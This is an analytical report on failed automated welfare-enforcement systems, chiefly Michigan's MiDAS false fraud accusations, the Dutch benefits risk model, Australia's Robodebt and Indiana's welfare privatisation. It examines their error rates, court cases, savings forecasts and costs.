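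Many people never saw the questionnaire because it concerned benefits that had ended long before. Some cases went back to 2007, since the agency used MiDAS for a six-year "look back" at old claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose benefits stopped in June 2013, got an email in May 2014 asking her to check her account. She did not respond, and a year later the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She testified that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and ignored letters in her account because she was no longer claiming benefits.

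Kristen Mendyk had chosen to receive letters by mail and then moved. The post office returned several of the agency's letters as undeliverable. The agency still collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016.

Appealing on time did not always protect people. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in the main state lawsuit, used the agency's website to contest a demand for $19,910. The state hearings office returned his case to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September, the agency read what he had submitted and accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits. It declared its earlier decisions "null and void" and returned the money.

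### Staff who followed the same rules

The system's logs marked each step the computer took with the word "batch". Mendyk's cases passed through their final stages in seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., so probably no one read them. In the file of another claimant, Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside almost every step. She too had failed to answer a questionnaire, which the agency had sent to an old address, and staff also found fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

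Employees could reach the same wrong answers as the computer because the agency had told them to apply the same logic trees. The agency wrote those rules, partly on CSG's advice, and FAST turned them into code. CSG recommended spreading a person's earnings when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh for claimants, though in hindsight that reluctance was a useful check.

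CSG also gave some better advice, which was to state on the questionnaire that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, and to have an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The agency did neither, and its new form left out an earlier warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. But CSG had also helped write the request for bids, which required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The state was therefore seeking full automation before FAST wrote any code for it.

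### Records the software could not read

The logic trees only partly explain the false accusations. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a 2017 article from the Detroit Free Press, draws on records the newspaper obtained under Michigan's freedom of information law. The records suggest that the agency failed to move all the data from its 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS and corrupted or permanently lost some of it.

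Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly reported in August 2013 that he had quit his job, but the software still issued a fraud accusation against him. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud, and the judge blamed a "glitch". A second fault affected newer documents. When claimants sent forms by post or fax, the scanned copies went into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read, so people who had answered the agency's questions could still be treated as if they had not replied.

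CSG knew of these problems by 2014. In May it reported that the source documents for converted cases were often no longer available. In September it reported that tasks involving old cases made up a third of the agency's workload. The agency would not confirm or deny to the newspaper that an import fault existed.

The missing data sometimes led to mistakes that at first favoured the claimant. Gregory Saltzman opened a new claim but did not meet the legal requirement to register for work. The system did not detect this and paid him for months, after which the agency accused him of fraud. Such mistakes fit the incompetence explanation, since incompetence would produce errors in both directions. But the rule about unanswered questionnaires could only favour the agency, which adopted it deliberately.

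It is hard to say how much of the harm each cause produced. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had partly handled:

- In 72 percent, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the Labor Department later disallowed.
- In 15 percent, it had since obtained new information from the claimant.
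- In 7.5 percent, information had arrived after the original decision but was already on file.
- In 5 percent, there had been no overpayment at all.
- In the remaining 0.5 percent, the hearings office had sent the case back.

Lost data could explain some of these reversals, but averaging was clearly the main problem in this group. The agency published no similar breakdown for cases the computer decided alone, where unread documents probably mattered more.

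### How many accusations were wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93 percent error rate, comes from a review that U.S. Representative Sander Levin of Michigan made public in December 2016. According to Bridge Michigan, the agency had by then reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, and it confirmed 1,462 as fraud. The rate applies only to cases that the computer decided without human review, not to all the agency's findings.

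In August 2017, the agency finished reviewing the cases of people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| Announced | Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
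| May 2017 | Partly handled by staff, interim result | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Decided by the computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Started by the computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017 | All unappealed findings | 62,784 | 70% |

The 85 percent figure is the better estimate for decisions made by the computer, because it covers many more cases. If the first 22,427 cases are among the 40,195 and their results did not change, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest. At the start of the year, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with legislature* (2017) had put the number of cases decided by the computer at about 22,000, and the agency did not explain why it had since grown to 40,195. The agency may have reclassified some cases it had earlier counted as partly handled by staff,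 since that group shrank from about 28,000 to 22,589.

The error rate was unacceptably high for findings of fraud even when an investigator was involved. The rate was lower in those cases, but this does not show that human review halved the errors, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and the ones it sent them may have been stronger.

Three totals circulate in accounts of the scandal, and people often confuse them:

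- **20,000** is roughly the number of findings that the agency had reversed by December 2016. Officials and newspapers often described these cases as people.
- **40,000** is the agency's estimate from early 2017 of the people involved in the roughly 50,000 cases then under review. It includes people whose findings the agency later confirmed. Carr's figure of about 40,000 wrongly accused seems to come from this estimate, and Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) used it for the number of workers able to sue.
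- **50,000** was at first a number of cases. In the final review it became a number of people, 49,910, who between them had more than 62,000 cases.

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings in all but did not announce how many people these concerned. The number would be roughly 35,000 if each person's findings were either all reversed or all confirmed, and higher if many people had one finding reversed and another confirmed. So 40,000 is a reasonable guess at the number of people wrongly accused, though the people who repeat it have usually misread its source.

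A reversed fraud finding did not necessarily mean that the person owed nothing. The Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, stated that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. That can be true despite the earlier finding that 72 percent of reversals came from averaged wages, because the 72 percent applied only to cases that staff had partly handled, which made up less than a quarter of all reversals. The 70 percent is therefore the rate of false fraud accusations. The share of false debts is unknown and was probably lower.

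The agency was also reviewing its own work, and its confirmations deserve some doubt. In 2017, while going through bankruptcy, Mendyk and Cole both signed court settlements admitting fraud. Mendyk later said she had reported the wrong wages by mistake, and Cole said she had never received any of the agency's messages.

### What the agency and its contractors argued

Moffett-Massey, the director from 2014, testified that nobody had automated these decisions before and that her staff had no reason to think federal rules prohibited it. She had the automated fraud decisions turned off around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. That month, FOX 17's *Unemployment agency significant changes on the way to avoid false fraud determinations* (2015) reported that Stephanie Comai, head of the agency's parent body, had promised that an employee would examine the facts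 of each case before the agency ruled it fraud.

The agency continued to defend automated fraud findings after it had stopped making them. In September 2015, a Labor Department official wrote to Moffett-Massey that every finding of fraud required a full investigation and that an automated system could not make such a finding. She replied that her staff had spent countless hours in the manuals without finding that limit. In November, the department formally concluded that the practice had violated federal regulations.

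In a 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited a state law that was in force while Michigan's unemployment agency was developing MiDAS, its fraud system. The law required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. In his view, a computer program was clearly not a representative.

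Some officials had doubts at the time. Geskey, a lawyer and former director who later ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his superiors did not act on his advice. He acknowledged that he had never reviewed whether spreading people's income was legal. As in Australia, a lawyer at the agency saw part of the problem, so a shortage of lawyers does not explain why the agency went ahead.

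FAST and CSG argued that they had only carried out the agency's instructions and that the decisions were the state's. They also called automated decision-making a "myth" because MiDAS used no artificial intelligence and human examiners had handled most of the plaintiffs' cases. Lawson replied that the software's sophistication did not matter, because the plaintiffs objected to the rigid application of rules that required a finding of fraud, whether a computer or an employee applied them.

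### What the courts decided

The central issue in the lawsuits was due process, the constitutional requirement that a government give people notice and a fair hearing before taking their property. The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center (a legal charity in Detroit) and several claimants settled a federal suit against the agency's officials in early 2017. The state agreed to suspend collections and review the fraud findings made while the computer was deciding cases. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency would also send fraud decisions by post as well as email, obtain wage records that showed which week a person had worked, and wait for the result of an appeal before collecting. The agency stressed that it had already adopted many of these reforms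 since 2015.

Bauserman's class action, filed in 2015, sought damages from the state. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline for suing ran from when the state first took a person's property. The ruling saved Bauserman's own claim but excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. People whom MiDAS accused early and who paid promptly were therefore among the least likely to qualify.

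In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The majority decided only whether the allegations, if proved, would entitle the claimants to damages, and did not examine the evidence. The case then settled for $20 million, so no trial tested the allegations. The settlement covered about 3,200 people, perhaps a tenth of those the agency had wrongly accused.

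In their federal suit, Cahoo and others sought to hold individuals and contractors responsible. In his 2021 ruling, Lawson found that the questionnaires did not properly inform people that the agency suspected them of fraud. He dismissed the claims against three managers but let those against Moffett-Massey, Geskey, FAST and CSG continue. He thought a jury could hold CSG partly responsible because it was foreseeable that the agency would follow its advice on income spreading, which he described as "falsified evidence". FAST could not rely solely on the agency's orders as a defense because it had promised that its letter templates would meet legal requirements on delivery.

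Moffett-Massey and Geskey appealed and won on qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits for damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the majority at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them. The state took their money months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal, and no earlier case had clearly prohibited this. The court left open whether the forms themselves were unconstitutional. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at that point.

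The litigation therefore did not establish much about blame, despite its length. The state paid some of the victims, and the two senior officials avoided personal liability. The Labor Department reached the firmest legal conclusion about automated fraud findings without a trial.

### The 2017 reforms and the replacement for MiDAS

A new state law prohibited the agency from finding a claimant guilty of fraud without human verification and shortened the period for which it could pursue old cases (Associated Press, January 2017). Wanda Stokes, by then head of the parent body, apologised for the false accusations. The fourfold penalty was set in law, so the agency could not lower it, but she planned to ask legislators for a more reasonable one. The agency also replaced its leaders, created an investigations division and began rewriting its letters.

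Human verification alone was unlikely to be enough, because agency staff had already produced thousands of false findings by applying the logic trees. The new rules on weekly wage records were probably at least as valuable, because they removed the main reason for reversals in staff-handled cases.

MiDAS stayed in use for another 11 years without the power to decide fraud cases alone. In April 2023 the state hired Deloitte to replace it (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The replacement, now called MiUI, missed its planned December 2025 launch because of technical problems (NFIB, *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026*, 2026). Its tax functions started first. In November 2026 the agency closed its offices, website and phone lines for a week to transfer claimants' current and historical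 records (Briscoe, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*, 2026). Given what happened to the data in 2013, this transfer needs an independent check more than any other part of the project.

MiUI went fully live on 9 November. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that officials want it to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims. Claimants now confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks. It is too early to know how accurate the system is, but Deloitte's record in the state gives some reason for caution. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a Michigan woman who lost months of health coverage because of an error in another benefits system.

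The agency was arguably in political distress again when it signed the Deloitte contract. In the previous two years it had changed directors, lost the Bauserman ruling and faced criticism for paying billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic. The federal government has since taken back several million dollars meant for improving state unemployment systems, and Michigan and 13 other states are suing to recover the money (Hedin, 2026, *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*). Before anyone knows whether MiUI works, researchers could record the agency's condition when it signed the contract.

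## Financial records: promised savings and actual costs

An agency that wants a new fraud or debt system usually has to tell a finance ministry how much money the system will save. Comparing that forecast with the actual results can show whether the agency overclaimed, as long as the records also show what officials knew when they made the forecast. The Dutch tax office's forecast survives, along with the calculations behind it, and Australia's royal commission added up what Robodebt cost. In Michigan, the clearest financial record is of the penalties collected.

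### How a savings estimate is built

Let N be the number of cases the agency will examine, h the share in which it will find a debt, a the average debt, k the share of that money it will collect and keep, and C the cost of running the system. The forecast saving is

N × h × a × k − C.

Modest optimism about each factor in a savings forecast can make the total far too high. Suppose an agency plans 100,000 reviews at a total cost of $10 million. It expects half of them to reveal a debt, averaging $1,000, and expects to collect 60 percent of the money. That would bring in $30 million and save $20 million after costs. If the number of reviews, the share that reveal a debt, the average debt and the collection rate are each a fifth lower than forecast, and the total cost stays the same, the system brings in $12.3 million and saves $2.3 million.

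An agency can easily inflate h by treating every unanswered letter as a debt. The weakness of k is that it depends on whether the debts were lawful, since refunds of unlawful debts can wipe out the savings years later.

### A Dutch forecast that became a target

The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, completed its estimate in August 2013, four months after launching the risk model. Its *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (2013) covers five measures for checking applications before paying them, the largest of which was the model. The tax office expected to hold back 251,000 applications a year, 120,000 of them because of the model. It assumed that 40 percent of the applicants would not be entitled to the money.

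Without the new measures, staff would have found the mistakes later and reclaimed the money. The tax office therefore counted as a saving only the half it expected never to get back. Childcare benefit averaged €4,000 a year and made up about 77,700 of the applications, on the assumed split between benefits, so its part of the saving was

77,700 × 0.4 × €4,000 × 0.5 ≈ €62 million a year.

The forecast for all benefits together was €122.8 million a year, less €33 million in costs. The net saving for 2014 was much higher, at €212.6 million, because stopping a payment saves the whole amount at once, while the recoveries it replaces would have arrived about two years later. That timing would appeal to a government looking for money in next year's budget.

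The tax office tested how far the long-term saving depended on its assumptions. The last row below adds a test it did not run.

| Assumption changed | Net saving a year |
|---|---|
| None | €89.8 million |
| Model selects 40,000 applications, not 120,000 | €50 million |
| Model selects 200,000 | €130 million |
| 30% of applicants have no right to the money, not 40% | €60 million |
| 50% have no right to it | €120 million |
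| 40,000 applications and 30% | €30 million |
| 80% of the money would be unrecoverable later, not 50% | €182 million |
| 10% would be unrecoverable later | loss of about €8 million |

The 10 percent comes from a footnote in the business case and was the share of all reclaimed benefits that the tax office was failing to recover in 2013. The tax office reasonably assumed a higher share for the selected cases because it expected more fraud among them. But the 50 percent was an expert's guess, and the only alternative the tax office tested was more favourable. The measures would have lost money if the true share had been below about 13 percent. Since the tax office disclosed both figures, this looks more like optimism than overclaiming.

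The assumption that 40 percent of applicants would have no right to the money seems cautious, because the success rate supposedly rose from 30 percent to more than 85 percent in the model's first three months. But selected applicants had to prove their claims, sometimes in person, under the motto "No show, no money". If staff counted people who failed to appear as successful detections, part of that rise reflected missed appointments.

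The forecast then became a commitment. *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2020), an exchange of parliamentary questions and answers, describes the arrangement. In it, Alexandra van Huffelen, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, told Renske Leijten, a member of parliament, that the ministries funding the benefits had given up €33 million a year to pay for the extra checks. If the savings fell below that sum, the tax office would have to compensate the ministries.

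The Benefits Service monitored its results against a target of €25 million a year, separate from the €25 million target for fraud savings set in 2011. In 2015 and 2018 it adjusted the number of applications it selected as high-risk because it would otherwise have missed the target for at least one benefit. The number of people under suspicion therefore depended partly on how much money the checks had to bring in. This is the strongest evidence in the Dutch case for the revenue motive described earlier, though Van Huffelen said that the target was not in the tax office's management agreements and that the Benefits Service's budget did not depend on the results.

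The tax office's counting method also distorted the savings figures. About 8 percent of the selected applications and changes led to a higher benefit than the person had asked for, but the tax office did not subtract these increases from the savings. It also counted savings only on the remaining payments for that year, so checks early in the year counted for more than later ones.

The forecast number of cases proved far too high. The Benefits Service picked about 33,000 applications for checks in the years when it adjusted its selection, fewer than the lowest estimate in the business case, partly because it lacked the staff for more. In 2018 it reported that it would miss even the €25 million, and that its checks were leading to corrections less often than before. Officials stopped monitoring the savings in early 2019.

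An advisory committee later called requiring enforcement to pay for itself a form of moral corruption. Van Huffelen agreed with the committee in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister-President* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2020).

### Robodebt's projected A$4.7 billion

The government expected Robodebt to save A$4.7 billion, according to findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in Ikonomou, Osborne and Brown's *Robodebt prosecutions loom after 'gross betrayal'*. The commission wrote of the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings. It estimated that the scheme saved A$406.2 million and cost A$971.4 million to run, suspend and wind back, in a passage the prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. On those estimates, the scheme lost A$565.2 million.

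The A$4.7 billion covers more than the proposal that Cabinet's spending committee approved in March 2015, because the government extended the scheme twice. The budget measures were:

- **May 2015.** The Australian Government's *Budget Measures 2015-16* lists a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments. The package was meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.
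- **December 2015.** The mid-year budget update added two more financial years of income records, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a lobby group's collection of passages from the report.
- **December 2016.** The next update added another three years. ACOSS's *Summary of new major MYEFO 2016-17 measures affecting low income households* (2016) puts the expected savings from that update's welfare integrity measures at A$2.1 billion.

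The first and last packages add up to A$3.6 billion, so the December 2015 extension presumably accounts for most or all of the remaining A$1.1 billion of the A$4.7 billion total. The packages also included measures other than income matching, such as more contact with people on benefits. If the total includes their expected savings, comparing it with the A$406 million actually saved exaggerates the shortfall. But the original proposal alone was supposed to save about A$1.1 billion, and the whole scheme saved little more than a third of that.

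Officials overestimated the share of people who owed money by treating all 866,857 discrepancies as probable debts. To save A$1.1 billion, the department had to recover an average of about A$1,270 per discrepancy, including those where the person owed nothing. In a later phase of the scheme, about 48 percent of people who received an initial letter ended up with no debt. At that rate, the department would have needed an average of about A$2,440 from each of the rest. The forecast also depended on the department handling nearly every case online, with hardly any staff time, and being allowed to keep the money.

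Some politicians and officials had reason to doubt robodebt's financial forecast before the government adopted it. Bajkowski (2022), in *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live*, reported on Cabinet papers in which senior ministers expressed serious misgivings about its main financial assumptions and questioned whether the department's repeated compliance drives were giving value for money. A shortage of money might be expected to encourage such scrutiny, but it did not stop the scheme.

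Few people responded to the reviews in the 2015 pilots. The royal commission concluded that, at the same response rate nationally, about 60 percent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Throughout 2016, senior managers told the minister about record numbers of reviews and the savings from them, but left out the problems that staff had reported.

The government also budgeted for more appeals. The Australian Government's *Appendix A*, which lists policy decisions made since the 2016 election campaign, allocates about A$11 million a year to the appeals tribunal for a package called Better Management of the Social Welfare System. The 2015 package allocated only A$1.4 million over four years, apparently to the same tribunal. Officials must have expected many more people to dispute their debts, though not necessarily to win.

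The first forecast may have been partly an honest mistake about how many people owed money, but the claim that the scheme needed no legislation was dishonest. The A$2.1 billion forecast of December 2016 is much harder to excuse, because by then the department had the pilot results and warnings from its own staff. The royal commission similarly concluded that Stuart Robert, a later minister responsible for the scheme, had defended it with statistics "which he knew could not be right".

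### What Australia has paid since

The A$1.751 billion in debts that the government cancelled appears to include debts people had already paid, because it nearly equals the A$1.76 billion that the prime minister gave as the total of all the unlawful debts. Adding the government's A$746 million in refunds to it would therefore probably count the paid debts twice.

The first settlement of the robodebt class action distributed about A$112 million in 2022. Money magazine calculated that 54 percent of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50. The lawyers appealed after the royal commission revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigators, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, it provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60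 million for administration. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Adding the cancelled debts to the two settlements gives the same total. That sum counts money the government had no right to as a loss, and it leaves out the cost of running the scheme. A better estimate starts with the royal commission's net loss of A$565 million, which seems to include the first settlement, and adds the second, worth up to A$548.5 million. On that basis, a scheme that was supposed to save billions has cost the government about A$1.1 billion.

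This estimate leaves out wider costs to the economy and society, such as the time people spent looking for old payslips and the medical care they needed. The royal commission did not try to quantify these costs. The savings are also uncertain, because staff might have recovered some of the same money through the older checks.

### Michigan's penalty fund

MiDAS cost $52 million according to Bridge Michigan (2024) and $47 million according to other accounts. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to about $155 million by 2016, an increase of roughly three times the system's cost. Legislators used some of the money to help balance the state budget.

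Some of the people who paid penalties had committed fraud, so that increase does not measure how much money MiDAS brought in through false accusations. The fund would also have grown if the agency had simply resumed collecting the penalties it had neglected before the audit.

Fraud findings carried a fourfold penalty on top of repayment, so a mistake about the share of people who had cheated had five times the financial effect it would have had if the cases were ordinary overpayments. In 2017 the agency reversed 70 percent of its unappealed fraud findings and lost the right to the penalties in those cases, even where the person still owed the original overpayment.

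The $20 million settlement is about an eighth of what the fund held in 2016. It averages about $6,250 for each of the roughly 3,200 people covered, before legal fees. The state also budgeted $78 million to replace MiDAS, though it would have needed a new system eventually. Unless Michigan's refunds were very large, the state may have made money from MiDAS, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people.

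This evidence does not show that officials overstated the expected savings. Testing that would require the savings forecast behind the 2011 contract and the evidence the agency had at the time. The state benefited from the penalties because it used the fund to balance the budget, but that does not show that anyone designed the system for that purpose.

### The Dutch compensation bill

The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer in March 2026 that it had spent about €6.9 billion on redress by the end of 2025 and expected the total to reach no more than €11.6 billion. Most of the financial damage probably had causes other than the 2013 measures, so it is unfair to compare the full amount with the savings forecast from those measures. On that comparison, the forecast savings of €89.8 million a year would take 77 years to cover the amount already spent.

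Only about €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion had been spent on the main compensation payments. The government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, and those whose full assessments were complete had received €40,400 on average. Parents who claimed further losses received about €76,000 more on average, in some 1,700 settlements through the independent foundation SGH.

Redress is also expensive to administer. The organisation that handles it grew from the equivalent of 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later. It still missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that courts had set for it to decide cases.

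The bill is a poor measure of harm because the government chose to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever they had lost. About 60 percent of recognised parents received exactly that amount. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The Ministerie van Financiën rejects this in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the tax office had stopped because they did not answer its letters. Postal records show that the tax office sent a standard letter, but not how the parent reacted.

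The junior minister, Sandra Palmen, declined to reassess the cases because that would require hearing every parent's story again, so the true number of overpayments may never be known. Some parents surely received more than they had lost, but the initial check wrongly rejected 14,805 others, who had to wait for a full assessment to be recognised as victims.

### How these forecasts compare with ordinary projects

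Large IT projects often run late or over budget, whether or not the buyer is in distress. Alexander Budzier and Bent Flyvbjerg's *Overspend? Late? Failure?* (2012) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects. The typical project kept to its budget but took 24 percent longer than planned, and 18 percent exceeded their budgets by more than a quarter.

Forecasts of benefits matter more here than forecasts of costs. *Delivering Large-Scale IT Projects on Time, on Budget, and on Value* (2012), by the consultants Michael Bloch, Sven Blumberg and Jürgen Laartz, found that large IT projects delivered on average 56 percent less value than predicted. Robodebt's savings fell 91 percent short of the forecast A$4.7 billion, or 63 percent short if only the original proposal's forecast is counted. In 2018, the Dutch measures saved about 80 percent less than forecast, assuming the monitoring covered the same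 savings as the business case.

Both projects did worse than average, but the average includes private companies, and "value" can mean much more than money recovered. If the typical large project delivers less than half of what its promoters predicted, many must do as badly as these two, so the size of the shortfall is weak evidence that distress made the forecasts worse. Documents showing what officials knew are better evidence of overclaiming, and they are available largely because the scandals led to inquiries.

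In 2023, while the work was still under way, Britain's National Audit Office reported that the benefits department planned to spend about £70 million on advanced analytics over three years and expected this to help save about £1.6 billion by 2030-31. The expected saving is about £23 for every pound spent, compared with €3.70 for every euro in the Dutch forecast, though the British forecast covers a longer period.

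Auditors can check the department's own count of savings against the overpayment rate estimated from random samples. In Universal Credit, that rate fell from 12.4 percent in 2023-24 to 9.7 percent the following year. The auditor accepted that the department was making progress, but still qualified its opinion on the accounts because so much money was going to the wrong people. The sampling does not show how much of the improvement came from analytics, since the department had also assigned thousands of staff to review existing claims.

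## Comparison cases from other agencies

If distress makes algorithmic systems fail, agencies under less strain should mostly avoid serious failures, and distressed agencies should rarely run a system that works. Cases from six countries allow a rough test of both expectations. Most of these systems became known through a lawsuit, an audit or a newspaper investigation, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often systems succeed at distressed agencies.

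### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract with a group of companies led by IBM. The companies took over much of the work of deciding who got food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Instead of waiting to see a caseworker, applicants now applied online or by phone and faxed in their documents. According to The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*, the software split each case into tasks and queued them for any available worker, so nobody followed an application from start to finish. A missed phone call or one unreadable page among dozens could lead to a denial. The software only just counts as an algorithmic system, because it strongly shaped decisions but did not score anyone or calculate debts.

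A two-year window codes Indiana as financially distressed, but a one-year window probably would not. In February 2005 Education Week (2005) reported that the new governor, Mitch Daniels, was citing a $600 million deficit in the state budget. The state spent $201 million more than it took in that financial year, but it ended the next year, in June 2006, with a surplus of $371 million, according to *State achieves balanced budget, solvency* (2006), from Gov. Mitch Daniels' Newsroom. The deficit was also in the budget of the whole state. The welfare agency had a money problem of its own, since reforming it from within would have required a budget increase of more than $100 million, as Government Technology reported. But the coding rule does not count the cost of an alternative as distress.

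When Daniels accepted the plan in late November, his office expected it to save nearly $500 million in administrative costs over ten years, according to *Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes* (2006), from Gov. Mitch Daniels' Newsroom. That figure compared the plan with a hypothetical in-house modernisation costing $2.1 billion, not with the state's spending at the time. His office also expected large savings from fewer errors and less fraud, but nobody had estimated them. When Daniels signed the contract a month later, he said it would save taxpayers $1 billion. Unless someone had estimated those other savings in between, he was overclaiming.

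The project had several formal checks. A team from different state agencies reviewed it, and three federal agencies approved it after months of scrutiny, according to *Federal agencies give go-ahead to eligibility modernization proposal* (2006), from Gov. Mitch Daniels' Newsroom. The contract penalised IBM for missing its targets, and the state promised to complete each phase successfully before starting the next. But the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011) describes how weak these checks were. Daniels did not seek the legislature's approval, and the only public hearing was held after he had accepted the plan. The only rival group of bidders had dropped out. The head of the welfare agency had been a vice president of Affiliated Computer Services, the subcontractor with the largest share of the work, though Daniels called suggestions of favouritism "completely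 bogus".

Indiana also had warnings from elsewhere. Florida and Texas had already tried almost identical systems and had similar trouble, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *States stumble privatizing social services* (2006) appeared four months before Daniels signed the contract. Indiana still extended the system to 47 more counties after the first region ran into difficulties.

Before the contract, Indiana's rate of wrongly denying or closing food stamp cases was below the national average. In the 2008 financial year it rose to just over 13 percent, more than double the previous year's rate and the largest increase in the country. IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract* gives a rise in mishandled claims from 4.38 to 18.2 percent, presumably on a different measure. One 80-year-old woman lost her Medicaid payment because she had not called a hotline on a day she was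 in hospital with heart failure.

The Nation reports that more than a million residents had lost benefits or failed to get them by 2009, and that denials were 54 percent higher than in the previous three years. That total includes people who did not qualify. At the old rate there would have been about 650,000 denials, so the additional 350,000 or so are a better guide to the harm. Even that figure may be too high, because a recession brings in more applicants, some of them ineligible.

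Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009, and the state and IBM sued each other. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court held that IBM had materially breached the contract. Justice David (2016) wrote in *State v. International Business Machines Corp* that the recession, natural disasters and a surge in applications did not excuse the company, because the contract gave it ways to deal with them. A lower court then set the state's damages at $128 million, less nearly $50 million that the state owed IBM (WFYI, 2017). The Supreme Court affirmed an award of $125 million in direct damages (Case Clips, 2019). Because the case concerned liability for the breach, it did not establish how many people had wrongly lost benefits.

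Indiana's recovery is more useful evidence about distress than its failure is. The state kept the call centres and gave ACS a new eight-year contract worth $638 million, but managed the work itself and put caseworkers back in the field. In the 2010 financial year, 4 percent of food stamp denials were wrongful, compared with 8.4 percent nationally. By then the recession had cut the state's tax revenue, so its finances were worse than when Daniels signed the original contract. Advocates for claimants attributed the improvement to the returning caseworkers. A third of the counties had never left the old system, which may have lowered the statewide rate, but the rate had earlier risen to 13 percent even with those counties included.

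### Home-care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. It revised the formula in July 2011, a few months after the legislature had cut state spending on Medicaid by about $34 million, so the agency counts as financially distressed. Many people's budgets fell, and the agency refused to explain how it had calculated them, calling the formula a trade secret. The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued, and a court ordered the state to disclose it. The state had built the formula from its own past records after discarding about two thirds of them as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the results were too arbitrary to satisfy due process. The false accusation rate does not apply here because nobody was accused, but the harm was similar in that claimants lost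 money through a calculation they could not check.

In Arkansas, nurses had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. From January 2016 the state used a formula that sorted people into tiers by their answers to an assessment, which officials defended as more consistent than the nurses. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), in The Verge, describes a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. The software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, as emerged during the litigation, and the error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. In 2018 a state judge stopped the agency from using the formula because it had not given the public proper notice of the change. Without budget and staffing records from 2014 and 2015, a coder should record the agency's distress as "unknown".

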